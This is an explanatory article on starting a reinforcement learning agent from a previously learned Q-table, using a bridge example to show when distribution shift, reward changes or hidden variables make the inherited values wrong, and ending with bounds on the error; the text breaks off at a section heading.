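# Starting a reinforcement learning agent from a previously learned optimal Q-table: what it requires and when it is unsafe

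## What does it mean to start an agent from a learned Q*?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the simplest form, the agent keeps a table that lists, for each action in each situation, an estimate of the reward that will follow. These estimates usually start at zero, and the agent may need a great many trials to make them accurate. An engineer who has already trained one agent can spare a new agent some of those trials by copying the finished table into it. If training went well, the copied estimates are close to the optimal action values, usually written Q*.

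Copying the Q-table is trivial, but Q* is specific to one task, and the new agent may face a slightly different one.

### Tasks and optimal values

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that move, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), treats this as a requirement for how the designer describes the states. If the designer assigns the same state to two situations with different prospects, the table can't store different values for them.

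The discount factor is a number from 0 up to 1 by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Discounting also keeps endless tasks manageable, since a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

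A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The value of an action therefore depends on the values of the actions that come after it, and the Bellman optimality equation expresses this dependence:

Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. There is one equation for each state-action pair. For a finite MDP with γ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution, so a task has only one Q*, even when several policies are optimal.

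Someone who knows all the probabilities and rewards could in principle solve these equations directly, but this often takes too much computation. Sutton and Barto estimate that solving them for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, would take thousands of years on the fastest computers. This is why people are interested in learning the values from experience and keeping them afterwards.

With Q* in hand, acting well is easy. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest entry in the current state:

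π(s) = the action a that maximises Q(s, a)

If the entries equal Q*, this policy is optimal even though it only compares the current state's entries, because each entry already accounts for future rewards. The agent doesn't need to know where its actions lead, which makes a Q-table convenient to copy. But the table doesn't record the transitions and rewards that produced its values, so an agent with only the table can't check whether those values are still correct.

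### The bridge example

A task with five states can show most of what can go right and wrong. The agent begins at Start, and its goal is to reach End, where the episode (one run of the task) stops. The action Short leads to Bridge, and from there Cross leads to End with a reward of 10. The action Long leads through Detour1 and Detour2 to End, also with a reward of 10. All other rewards are zero, each action in a given state always has the same outcome, and γ is 0.9.

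| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Short | Bridge | 0 | 9 |
| Start | Long | Detour1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Bridge | Cross | End | 10 | 10 |
| Detour1 | Continue | Detour2 | 0 | 9 |
| Detour2 | Continue | End | 10 | 10 |

We can compute the values by applying the Bellman equation backwards from End, which is terminal and so has value zero. Crossing earns 10 at once, so Q*(Bridge, Cross) = 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10. Short earns nothing at once and leads to a state worth 10, so Q*(Start, Short) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the Long route, the last step is worth 10 and the step before it 9, so Q*(Start, Long) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The action gap at Start is the difference between these two values, 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, and it exists only because Long reaches the same reward one step later.

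This is the training environment. The agent later acts in the deployment environment, which differs only in that the bridge has become unreliable. With probability p the crossing fails, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode without the reward of 10. Any difference between the two environments, whether in start states, transitions, rewards or observations, is a distribution shift. Whatever p is, an agent with the copied table starts with entries of 10 for Cross and 9 for Short.

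### How the table fills and how the agent uses it

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, the classic method for learning Q* without a model of the environment, in 1989. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), is a new estimate of the action's value, calculated from the observed reward and the table's highest entry for the next state. The step size α is the fraction of the way the old entry moves towards the target. Suppose the table is all zeros, α is 0.5, and the agent goes over the bridge. The entry for Short stays at 0 because Bridge still has the value 0, while the entry for Cross rises to 5. On a second trip, Short rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25 and Cross to 7.5. Value spreads backwards from the reward by one step per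 trip, which is a large part of why learning from scratch is slow.

A purely greedy agent can settle on a route too early. If the agent above happens to take Long on its first three trips instead, Q(Start, Long) reaches about 1.01 while Q(Start, Short) is still 0, and if it always acts greedily after that, it never tries the better route. The usual remedy is the ε-greedy policy, which takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all the actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the greedy action 95% of the time.

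Sutton and Barto tested how much this matters in *Multi-armed Bandits*, another chapter of the same book, using 2,000 random problems with a single state and ten actions. A greedy agent whose value estimates started at zero found the best action in about a third of the problems and received an average reward of roughly 1 per step, out of a possible 1.55. In the other problems, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards, and it never tried that action again. With ε = 0.1, the agent usually found the best action, but its random choices meant it took that action at most 91% of the time.

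Even an exact copy of Q* can overstate the reward an agent will collect if the agent keeps making random moves to explore, because Q* assumes optimal behaviour after the first action. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a grid in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Q-learning learned the values of the optimal path along the edge, but with ε = 0.1 the agent occasionally stepped off. Sarsa, a related method whose targets use the action the agent actually takes next, learned a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward while learning.

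### Three things to do with the copy

The simplest way to use inherited values is to freeze them, so that the agent follows the greedy policy and never updates an entry. If the values are exact and the environment is unchanged, the agent acts optimally from the first step. Only the ranking of actions within each state matters, so adding 50 to both entries at Start would not change its behavior. But because the agent never updates its values, it sets off for the bridge again in the next episode even after a failed crossing.

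Alternatively, the agent can use the inherited values as its initial estimates and keep learning. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, take the initial values as given, and their proof that Q-learning converges to Q* under suitable conditions does not require those values to be zero. Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007), in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, used the final action values from a source task as the initial values in a target task. The values can be copied directly if the two tasks have the same states and actions; otherwise, someone has to supply a mapping that pairs each action and state variable of the target task with its closest counterpart in the source.

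Taylor and colleagues concede that transferring action values looks odd at first, since they are about the most task-specific thing an agent learns. In balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the values encode details like how fast to push the cart left when the pole leans at a certain angle. Someone moving on to balancing two poles might expect more general lessons to carry over, such as keeping away from the end of the track. Yet in their experiments, which used function approximators (compact formulas that stand in for a table), the detailed values sped up learning on a similar task. They claimed only that the transferred values should bias the agent towards learning faster, not that it would perform well from the first step. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, similarly explain that the old values steer which actions the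 agent tries in the new task, and so which experience it collects.

For a learning agent, the size of the entries matters as well as their order, because each target includes the entry of a later state. If the 10 at Bridge is too high, every trip to Bridge also keeps the entry for Short too high.

The remaining option is to keep the table as a reference and let a planner work on a copy. The planner needs a model that predicts the next state and reward for a given action. The best-known design that combines such planning with Q-learning is Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1990. A Dyna agent learns a model as it goes and applies the learning update to both real and simulated steps. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes a planner that copies the entries for nearby states from a table of Q* values and revises the copy, leaving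 the original unchanged. On the bridge, a planner whose model included the risk of failure could lower its working entry for Cross without any real crossings, and the stored value of 10 would still be there if the bridge were repaired. This only helps if the model is right about the bridge, because a planner that relies on an old model will reproduce the old values.

### Zeros, high values or Q*

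Every learning agent starts from some table, so the choice is which initial values to use. Sutton and Barto consider the initial values a better place than the reward to put prior knowledge about how to do a task. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A helpful initial table changes where the search begins without changing the goal.

Starting every entry at zero favors no action, but zero is a high value in a task where all rewards are negative. High starting values affect which actions the agent tries. In the bridge example, suppose every entry before End starts at 20, α = 0.5, and the agent is greedy. If it takes Short on the first trip, that entry falls to 19 while the entry for Long stays at 20, so it takes Long on the second trip. Each action the agent tries loses value, so it turns to actions it has not tried. An entry is optimistic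 if it is at least as high as the true Q* of the environment the agent is in, and a table full of optimistic entries produces exploration without any random choices.

Sutton and Barto tested optimistic starting values on their ten-action problems, using +5 where the true values were mostly within a few units of zero. The optimistic greedy agent did worse than an ε-greedy agent at first, because it explored more, but did better later. They call the method a simple trick rather than a general solution. The incentive to explore fades as the entries come down, and it does not return if the task changes after that.

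Unlike both of these, a table that starts at Q* already matches its update targets in the bridge example's training environment. The target for Short is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which the entry already contains, and the same holds for the other four entries. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, so the update leaves it unchanged. Where outcomes are random, this is true only on average. Single outcomes push an entry up or down, and with a constant step size it keeps fluctuating around the correct value. A greedy agent that starts from exact values also has no reason to explore. It takes Short every time, so its entry for Long stays at 8.1 even if that number is no longer correct.

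How long a starting value affects the agent's estimates depends on the step size α. In a task with one state and a constant α, the initial entry has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n rewards. At α = 0.1, that is about 35% after ten rewards and about half a percent after fifty. If the agent takes a plain average of the rewards instead, the first reward completely replaces the initial entry. In tasks with several states, the old values also affect the update targets until the agent has revised the entries for later states.

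### What training actually leaves behind

So far "the copied table" has meant exact Q* values, which no finite training run guarantees. Watkins and Dayan's convergence result requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and they point out that early in learning the values may not accurately reflect the policy they imply.

The least reliable entries tend to be those for actions the agent learned to avoid. In a training run of about 60 episodes on the bridge task, starting from zeros with α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, Short has the higher value almost from the beginning, so only about 5% of the trips, or three, go by Long. By the end, the entry for Short is practically 9, but the entry for Long is only about 1.01, when its true value is 8.1. Nobody would notice this error during training, because the greedy policy still takes the right route every time. It starts to matter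 when the bridge becomes unreliable and the agent needs an accurate value for Long.

The same may be true, on a much larger scale, of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program. It played with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto think it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of the game's states, namely those that never come up against expert opponents. A start position or an opponent unlike those in training could lead to those states.

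Learned values can also be too high, because the target in Q-learning contains a maximum over estimates, and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large. Sutton and Barto show this maximisation bias in a task where one action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other leads to a state with many actions, all of which give very noisy rewards that average −0.1. Choosing the second action is always a mistake, but some of the estimates for the actions that follow it come out positive, and Q-learning at first strongly preferred it. Even in the long run, with ε and α both at 0.1, the agent chose it about 5% more often than it should have. Double Q-learning, which uses one table to pick the best action and a second to estimate its value, nearly eliminated the bias.

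An inherited entry can therefore be wrong in deployment for two reasons. It may differ from the Q* of the training environment, an error that more or better training can reduce. The Q* of the training environment may also differ from that of the deployment environment, and no amount of training in the old environment can remove this difference.

### Reusing values, 1985 to 2009

The practice is older than Q-learning. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics* (1985), Selfridge, Sutton and Barto studied a cart that must balance a pole by moving left and right along a short track. According to Taylor and Stone's 2009 survey, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, the learner first practised with a long, light pole and kept what it had learned as the pole became shorter and heavier. This took less total time than learning the hardest version directly.

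Later work varied other parts of the task. Satinder Singh (1992) split a large task into subtasks that differed only in their rewards. Minoru Asada and colleagues (1994) kept the rewards the same and changed the starting point, so that a robot learned to reach a goal from nearby before starting farther away. Taylor and colleagues used versions of Keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. Their source and target tasks could differ even in their states and actions.

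By 2009 researchers were transferring not only action values but also policies, models of the environment, rules and recorded experience. Nine of the methods in the main table of Taylor and Stone's survey transfer action values. In most of the work they reviewed, a person chose the source task and so had already judged it to be related to the target task. The reported successes therefore provide little evidence about what happens when that judgement is wrong.

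The survey also describes five measures of success, each comparing an agent that inherits knowledge with one that starts from scratch. Jumpstart is the inheriting agent's advantage in performance before any learning in the new task. Time to threshold is how long each agent needs to reach a chosen level of performance. Final, or asymptotic, performance is the level each agent reaches in the end. The other two measures are the total reward each agent collects along the way and the ratio of the inheriting agent's total to the other's.

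These measures can give completely different results, even on the unchanged bridge task. An agent that starts with a table of zeros picks its route at random and averages (9 + 8.1)/2 = 8.55. The agent with inherited values gets 9, so the jumpstart is 0.45. The difference in final performance is zero if the agent that started with zeros explores enough to find the short route. Time to threshold depends on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of 9, the inherited table saves all of the learning time, but with a threshold of 8 it saves none, because both agents start above 8. Taylor and Stone acknowledge that the choice of threshold can be arbitrary. They also object that jumpstart ignores learning and that it can be hard to tell when an agent has reached its final performance. They recommend reporting several measures together.

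All of these raise the question of whether to count the time spent on the earlier task as part of the inheriting agent's training time. Narvekar and colleagues call a comparison that ignores this time the weak transfer setting and one that includes it the strong setting. If the earlier training served only to speed up the later task, the strong setting is the fair one, and Taylor and colleagues applied it as their stricter test. The weak setting fits an agent that somebody trained for another reason and now wants to deploy, because the earlier time would have been spent anyway.

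Any of these comparisons can also show that an agent learns more slowly or performs worse with the inherited values than without them, which is called negative transfer. In 2009, Taylor and Stone knew of no transfer method for reinforcement learning that could guarantee a source task would be useful, and they listed avoiding irrelevant source tasks as an open problem.

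## When are the training values still correct after deployment?

Someone who knew the deployment environment exactly could check a copied table directly. They would put the entries into the Bellman equation, with the deployment environment's probabilities, rewards and discount factor, and see whether the two sides agree for every state and action. The equations have only one solution, so a table that passes this check is the deployment Q*, and a table that fails it for even one pair is not. Usually nobody knows the new environment that well, so people rely on assumptions that would make the copied values right:

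- The states and actions are the same, and their names mean the same things.
- Every action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities.
- The rewards and the discount factor are the same.
- The state description leaves out nothing that affects what happens next.
- Training covered every state-action pair the agent may meet, and the entries for those pairs had converged.

These assumptions are sufficient, but a table can be right without all of them. If Short led to Detour2 instead of Bridge, for example, it would still be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because both states are worth 10.

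### Transitions, rewards and the discount factor

The Bellman equation weights each possible next state by its probability. If the crossing fails with probability p, Cross is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. At p = 2%, Cross is worth 7.8 instead of 10. This lowers the value of Short from 9 to 7.02, which is less than the 8.1 for Long.

Only one transition has changed here, but two inherited entries are wrong. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) points out that a change in a few state-action pairs can alter values everywhere, because each value is a sum of rewards along the whole path that follows. In the bridge example, the error spreads only as far as Short. The detour never leads to the bridge, so the three entries on that route are still correct.

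Transitions can change for many reasons. Taylor and Stone give examples from mountain car, a standard test task in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. A stronger motor or a different surface would change where each action takes the car. Adding a safety measure can also change transitions. Jin and colleagues observe that an agent with a shield, a check that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, is no longer in the environment it trained in. Suppose a shield blocks the crossing and sends the agent back to Start. A frozen agent still has a value of 9 for Short, so it walks to the bridge and back forever and earns nothing.

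Q* depends on the rewards only through the average reward for each state-action pair. Cross would still be worth 10 if it led with equal probability to two exits, one with a reward of 20 and the other with none. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with the transitions and discount factor fixed, a change in rewards leaves Q* unchanged exactly when it leaves all of these averages unchanged. A toll of 2 on the bridge changes the average for Cross. This lowers the value of Cross to 8 and of Short to 7.2, so Long becomes the better route.

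You can't tell from the copied values how bad a failed crossing is, even if the −100 penalty was part of the reward function all along. The bridge never failed in training, so the penalty had a weight of zero, and the table would have been the same with a penalty of −1 or a bonus of 100. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards depend on the next state, the training Q* is compatible with any average reward in the new environment wherever the transitions differ.

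The designer chooses the discount factor, so a mismatch is easy to avoid, but a mismatch can change the values greatly. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) gives an example with one state and one action, which has a cost of 1 each time. The total discounted cost is 1 when γ is 0 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A different γ can also change the best action. If the long route gave a reward of 12 instead of 10, it would be worth 9.72 at γ = 0.9 and beat the short route. At γ = 0.5, the long route would be worth only 3, and the short route would be worth 5.

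### Renamed, new and missing actions

The agent looks up table entries by name, so the names must mean the same thing after deployment as they did in training. Taylor and Stone describe a mountain car that faces the other way in the new task, so Forward now accelerates it to the left. The labels match, but the entries for Forward and Backward are reversed. If somebody swapped the labels Short and Long in the bridge example, the value 9 would be assigned to the longer route, and the agent would take that route every time.

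The inter-task mappings of Taylor and colleagues deal with this by translating each new state variable and action into its closest old counterpart before copying. If χ_X is the mapping for state variables and χ_A the one for actions, the copying rule for a table is

Q_new(s, a) = Q_old(χ_X(s), χ_A(a))

For the reversed car, χ_A swaps Forward and Backward. Taylor and colleagues left the problem of learning the mappings to future work, and they concede that some pairs of tasks have no useful relationship.

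The closest counterpart is not always an equivalent one, so the translated values may still be wrong. A theorem that Ravindran and Barto proved in 2001 gives conditions under which they are exactly right. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, state it in terms of a function f, which assigns each state of one MDP to a state of another, and a function g_s, which does the same for the actions in state s. Here the first MDP is the deployment environment and the second is the training environment. Every training state and action must have at least one counterpart, and the discount factor must be the same. Two further conditions must hold for every state and action:

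- The expected reward for a in s equals the training reward for g_s(a) in f(s).
- For each training state, the total probability of moving from s to any of its counterparts equals the training probability of moving to that state from f(s) under g_s(a).

Then Q*(s, a) in deployment equals Q*(f(s), g_s(a)) in training. Such a pair of functions is called an MDP homomorphism.

Suppose the new environment has two reliable bridges and Short leads to either of them at random. Both can share the old entry of 10, since each gives the same reward and leads to the same place. If one is unreliable, it doesn't meet the conditions, and the old table has no correct value for it. The theorem also allows actions to be matched differently in different states. Taylor and Stone mention this as a possible extension of inter-task mappings, but say that existing methods worked well without it.

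Some actions in the new task may have no counterpart in the old one. For a mountain car that gains a hand brake, Taylor and Stone suggest a partial mapping, which carries over Forward and Backward and ignores the new action. The table's entries can then still be correct even though it no longer gives the best policy. For example, if a new ferry at Start reached End in one step with a reward of 10, the values of Short and Long would still be 9 and 8.1, because neither route returns to Start. But the ferry would now be the best action, and the table has no learned value for it.

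In general, adding an action can raise but not lower the true values of the existing actions, because the maximum in the Bellman equation is taken over more options. The values in a previously exact table may therefore be too low. Removing an action has the opposite effect, so the table's values for the remaining actions are either still exact or optimistic.

A mapping can help without being exact. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Transferred Knowledge* (2013) presents a method that uses transferred action values to explore a new task systematically, and its analysis shows that highly inaccurate and partial mappings can speed up learning.

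### Entries that training never filled in

The Bellman equation for Q* does not depend on where an episode starts, so an exact and complete table stays that way under any start-state distribution. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the initial distribution does not affect the optimal policy either. A different start-state distribution changes only which entries the agent uses.

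In the training run of about 60 episodes from the previous section, the agent took the long route only three times. After those trips, the Q-table entry is 4.5 at Detour1, where the true value is 9, and 8.75 at Detour2, where the true value is 10. A deployed agent that starts at Detour1 relies on these entries immediately. It still behaves correctly there because it has only one action, but in a state with several poorly learned actions it could easily choose the wrong one. Asada's robot was deliberately started from increasingly distant points, so it also faced unfamiliar states. The method worked because the robot kept learning at each stage, which a frozen agent does not do.

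An action's outcome, like the start state, can take an agent outside its training experience. A failed crossing might drop the agent into a river instead of ending the episode, and an agent that never fell in during training has learned nothing about rivers. Skalse and colleagues similarly say that nothing can be guaranteed when a reward function is learned in one environment and used in another whose reachable states differ greatly.

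Gaps like these are hard to see in a Q-table because every cell contains a number. The environment model in the planner that Jin and colleagues describe returns an empty result for any state-action pair it has not modeled, whereas a Q-table returns the initial value. If training started from zeros, a 0 may mean that the agent tried the action many times and earned nothing, or that it never tried the action. An engineer can tell these cases apart by saving a visit count with each entry, though a high count does not prove that the entry has converged.

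### Hidden variables

Shifts often go unnoticed because of a hidden variable, which affects the outcome of an action but is missing from the state description.

Suppose the bridge was always dry in training, and the state description is just "Bridge". Omitting the weather did no harm in training because it never varied. The description was Markov, the entries converged, and no test on the training data could have revealed a problem. After deployment it rains on half the days, and the crossing then fails 4% of the time. When the agent arrives in the rain, it looks up "Bridge" and finds a well-trained entry of 10. A completely new state would have been recognizable as new, but the agent's inputs are the same whether the bridge is wet or dry, so the first evidence of the change may be a failed crossing.

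Further training can't fully repair the table while the state description omits the weather. The same entry covers both dry and wet days, so its best value is the average, 7.8. An agent with that entry takes the detour every day and earns 8.1. An agent that could see the weather at Start would take the bridge on dry days and the detour on wet ones, averaging (9 + 8.1)/2 = 8.55. The frozen agent, which crosses the bridge in all weather, averages 7.02.

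Designers can also create hidden variables by simplifying the state description. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* distinguishes five ways of merging states. The strictest preserves the one-step model (each action's rewards and transitions). Looser ones preserve the action values of every policy, only Q*, or even less. In the training environment, Bridge and Detour2 can be merged even under the strictest rule if Cross and Continue share a name, because each state's only action leads to End with a reward of 10. The merged table is smaller and just as accurate until the bridge becomes unreliable. It then has a single entry for a safe path and a dangerous one. Panangaden and colleagues warn that small changes in the environment's parameters break this strict form of equivalence.

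Sometimes information that was available in training is missing after deployment. Rusu and colleagues study transfer using variants of old Atari games. In one version of Space Invaders, the invaders are invisible, and hitting one lights up the others only briefly. In a version of Breakout, the wall is invisible and hitting a brick lights up the rest only briefly, so the player has to remember which bricks are left. The rules are otherwise the same, but the current screen no longer shows everything the player needs. Situations that looked different in training now look identical, and their correct action values may differ.

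### Reward changes that keep the policy

Some changes make every value in the table wrong but leave the best actions unchanged. The simplest is to multiply all rewards by the same positive number, which multiplies every value by that number. With doubled rewards, Short is worth 18 and Long 16.2, so Short is still better. People rescale rewards for convenience; a Stanford University problem set, for example, multiplies rewards between 0 and R_max by (1 − γ)/R_max so that all values lie between 0 and 1. A frozen agent can keep using the old table. If the agent will keep learning, the engineer should multiply the table by the same factor so that the old entries and new rewards are on the same scale.

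Designers also add rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, which is called reward shaping. This can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids such problems. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state, and adds

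F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′.

If deployment adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition, where Φ is a potential function of the state, the optimal value changes from Q*(s, a) to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). In the Bellman equation, the next state's value falls by Φ(s′) whichever action the agent takes there. The discounted loss, γΦ(s′), cancels the bonus for arriving, leaving only −Φ(s). All action values in state s shift by the same amount, so the old table still ranks the actions correctly. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that adding the potential to the initial table has the same effect on learning as adding the extra rewards.

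In the bridge example, let Φ(Bridge) be 5 and every other potential 0. Arriving at the bridge adds a bonus of 4.5 and leaving it subtracts 5, so Cross is worth 5. Short is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, as before. The agent loses any bonus when it moves on, so it can't gain reward by going round in circles.

The potential of a terminal state has to be zero, because the agent never leaves that state and so the shaping reward never subtracts the potential it added on entry. This is why adding a constant c to every reward can affect tasks that end differently from tasks that don't. In an endless task, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to every entry, as *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) derives, and the policy stays the same. This is equivalent to potential-based shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. A task that ends cannot use this potential, because it is not zero in the terminal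 states.

In the bridge example, adding 2 to every reward changes the best route. Cross is now worth 12, so Short is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8. On the detour, the last step is worth 12 and the one before it 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, so Long is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12.8 = 13.52. The longer route collects the extra 2 one more time, which outweighs reaching the 10 one step later. An engineer who adds a small bonus for every step a robot stays upright, or shifts all rewards to make them positive, can therefore make an inherited policy suboptimal even if nothing else changes.

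Ng and colleagues proved that positive scaling and potential-based terms are the only reward changes that keep the optimal policy whatever the environment's transitions are. In a particular environment, many other changes may be harmless. On the bridge, cutting the reward at the end of the long route from 10 to 9 doesn't change the optimal route, because Short was already better. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of harmless changes for a given MDP. A new reward function r₂ keeps the same optimal actions if there is a function Ψ of the state such that the expected value of r₂ + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every previously optimal action and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Ψ is the new value of each state under optimal behavior. Checking this condition requires the same knowledge of the environment as solving the task again.

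### Three senses of "valid"

How accurate the table must be depends on how the agent uses it. The strictest requirement is that every entry equals Q* for the deployment environment. This matters when someone uses the values as forecasts of return, for instance to decide whether a trip is worth its fuel.

A frozen greedy agent only needs a table that ranks an optimal action first in each state it reaches. Csáji and Monostori cite a theorem that guarantees optimal greedy behavior if the errors in the values are small enough. The gaps between action values also matter if the agent sometimes takes lower-ranked actions, with a probability that depends on how much lower their values are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential-based shaping changes Q* but preserves these gaps.

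An optimistic entry for the best action can be enough for an agent that keeps learning, because the entries for worse actions fall as the agent tries them. If the best action's entry is too low, the agent may never try it. Wiewiora notes that in goal-reaching tasks, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial values are too low. It grows only polynomially if the values are optimistic and the environment is deterministic.

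The table below applies these three tests to the two actions at Start, where the inherited entries are 9 for Short and 8.1 for Long.

| Change in deployment | True value of Short | True value of Long | Equal values? | Same greedy action? | Best action's entry optimistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some episodes start at Detour1 | 9 | 8.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Potential of 2 at Start, 0 elsewhere | 7 | 6.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
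| Bridge fails 0.5% of the time | 8.505 | 8.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All rewards doubled | 18 | 16.2 | No | Yes | No |
| Bridge fails 2% of the time | 7.02 | 8.1 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 added to every reward | 12.8 | 13.52 | No | No | No |

Equal values guarantee the other two properties, but neither of those guarantees the other. With doubled rewards, the greedy action is right although its entry is far too low. With a 2% failure rate, the greedy action is wrong, but the entry for Long is still high enough that a learning agent will switch to it once failed crossings have lowered the entry for Short below 8.1. The agent may have to receive a penalty of −100 before it switches.

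When every reward rises by 2, an agent that learns but always acts greedily never finds that Long is now the better route. It starts by taking Short, and Short's entry climbs from 9 towards 12.8 while Long's stays at 8.1, so Short still looks better.

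## How wrong can inherited values be when the environment has changed?

Suppose the bridge now fails on one crossing in five, so p = 0.2. Cross is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 instead of 10, and Short is worth 0.9 × (−12) = −10.8 instead of 9. The long route is still worth 8.1. A frozen agent takes the bridge every time and averages −10.8 per episode, which is 18.9 less than it would get on the long route.

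We can calculate this because we know exactly what changed. If we knew only roughly how much the environment had changed, we would need an upper bound on how wrong any entry in the Q-table could be.

### Bounds for rewards, transitions and discounting

Csáji and Monostori prove three bounds on the difference between the Q* of two environments. Each covers a change in one part of the MDP. If R is the largest expected reward for any state-action pair, ignoring its sign, the largest error in the table is at most:

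- Δr / (1 − γ) when only the rewards change, where Δr is the largest change in any pair's expected reward
- γ · R · ΔP / (1 − γ)² when only the transitions change
- |γ₁ − γ₂| · R / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) when only the discount factor changes, from γ₁ to γ₂

ΔP is the largest total change in next-state probabilities for any state-action pair, where each total is the sum of the absolute changes. If an action always led to one state and now leads to another 20% of the time, the total is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. An older bound instead used the largest single change multiplied by the number of states. If one action is completely redirected in a task with 1,000 states, this factor is 1,000 in the older bound and 2 in the new one.

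The reward bound takes four steps to derive. Let D be the largest difference between the two tables, Q₁* and Q₂*.

1. Write the Bellman equation for each environment and subtract one from the other. The difference between Q₁*(s, a) and Q₂*(s, a) is the change in expected reward plus γ times the average difference between max Q₁*(s′, a′) and max Q₂*(s′, a′).
2. If no two corresponding entries differ by more than D, then the highest entries in a state can't differ by more than D either.
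3. An average of differences that are all at most D is also at most D. Every entry therefore differs by at most Δr + γD.
4. This includes the entry with the largest difference, so D ≤ Δr + γD. Rearranging gives D ≤ Δr / (1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) covers the case where the reward changes by the largest possible amount on every step, forever. An endless task in which every reward rises by the same amount meets the bound exactly, so a tighter bound requires more assumptions about the task.

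When transitions change, the same factor enters the bound twice. It enters once because a wrong next state causes an error equal to the difference between two state values, which can be as large as a lifetime of rewards. It enters again because the bound allows for this error on every step.

The squared factor makes the bound very loose when γ is close to 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to double counting. If the environments disagree about 1% of the probability on each step, the usual argument adds another 1% every time, and after enough steps the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the two environments still agree about, which is at least 0.99ᵗ after t steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the change in a policy's value is

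1/(1 − γ) − (1 − Δr) / (1 − γ(1 − ΔP/2))

Lobel and Parr show that their bound is exact in a task with two states. The agent earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second, and it originally stays in whichever state it starts in. In the changed environment, it slips from the first state into the second with probability 1% per step, so ΔP is 0.02. At γ = 0.99, the value of the first state falls from 100 to about 50.3. Lobel and Parr's bound gives this drop of 49.7, whereas Csáji and Monostori's bound allows a drop of 198, which is impossible because values must lie between 0 and 100. At γ = 0.9, the drop is 0.83, and Csáji and Monostori's bound of 1.8 is still informative.

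The discount factor γ is a special case. With a reward of 1 per step, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises a state's value from 10 to 100, and raising it again to 0.999 raises the value to 1,000. No constant multiple of the change in γ limits the change in value unless the designer keeps γ at or below some fixed number less than 1. Csáji and Monostori also show that any change in the discount factor has the same effect on the optimal values as some change in rewards. In this example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 has the same effect as keeping it at 0.9 and raising the reward from 1 to 10.

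### From wrong values to lost reward

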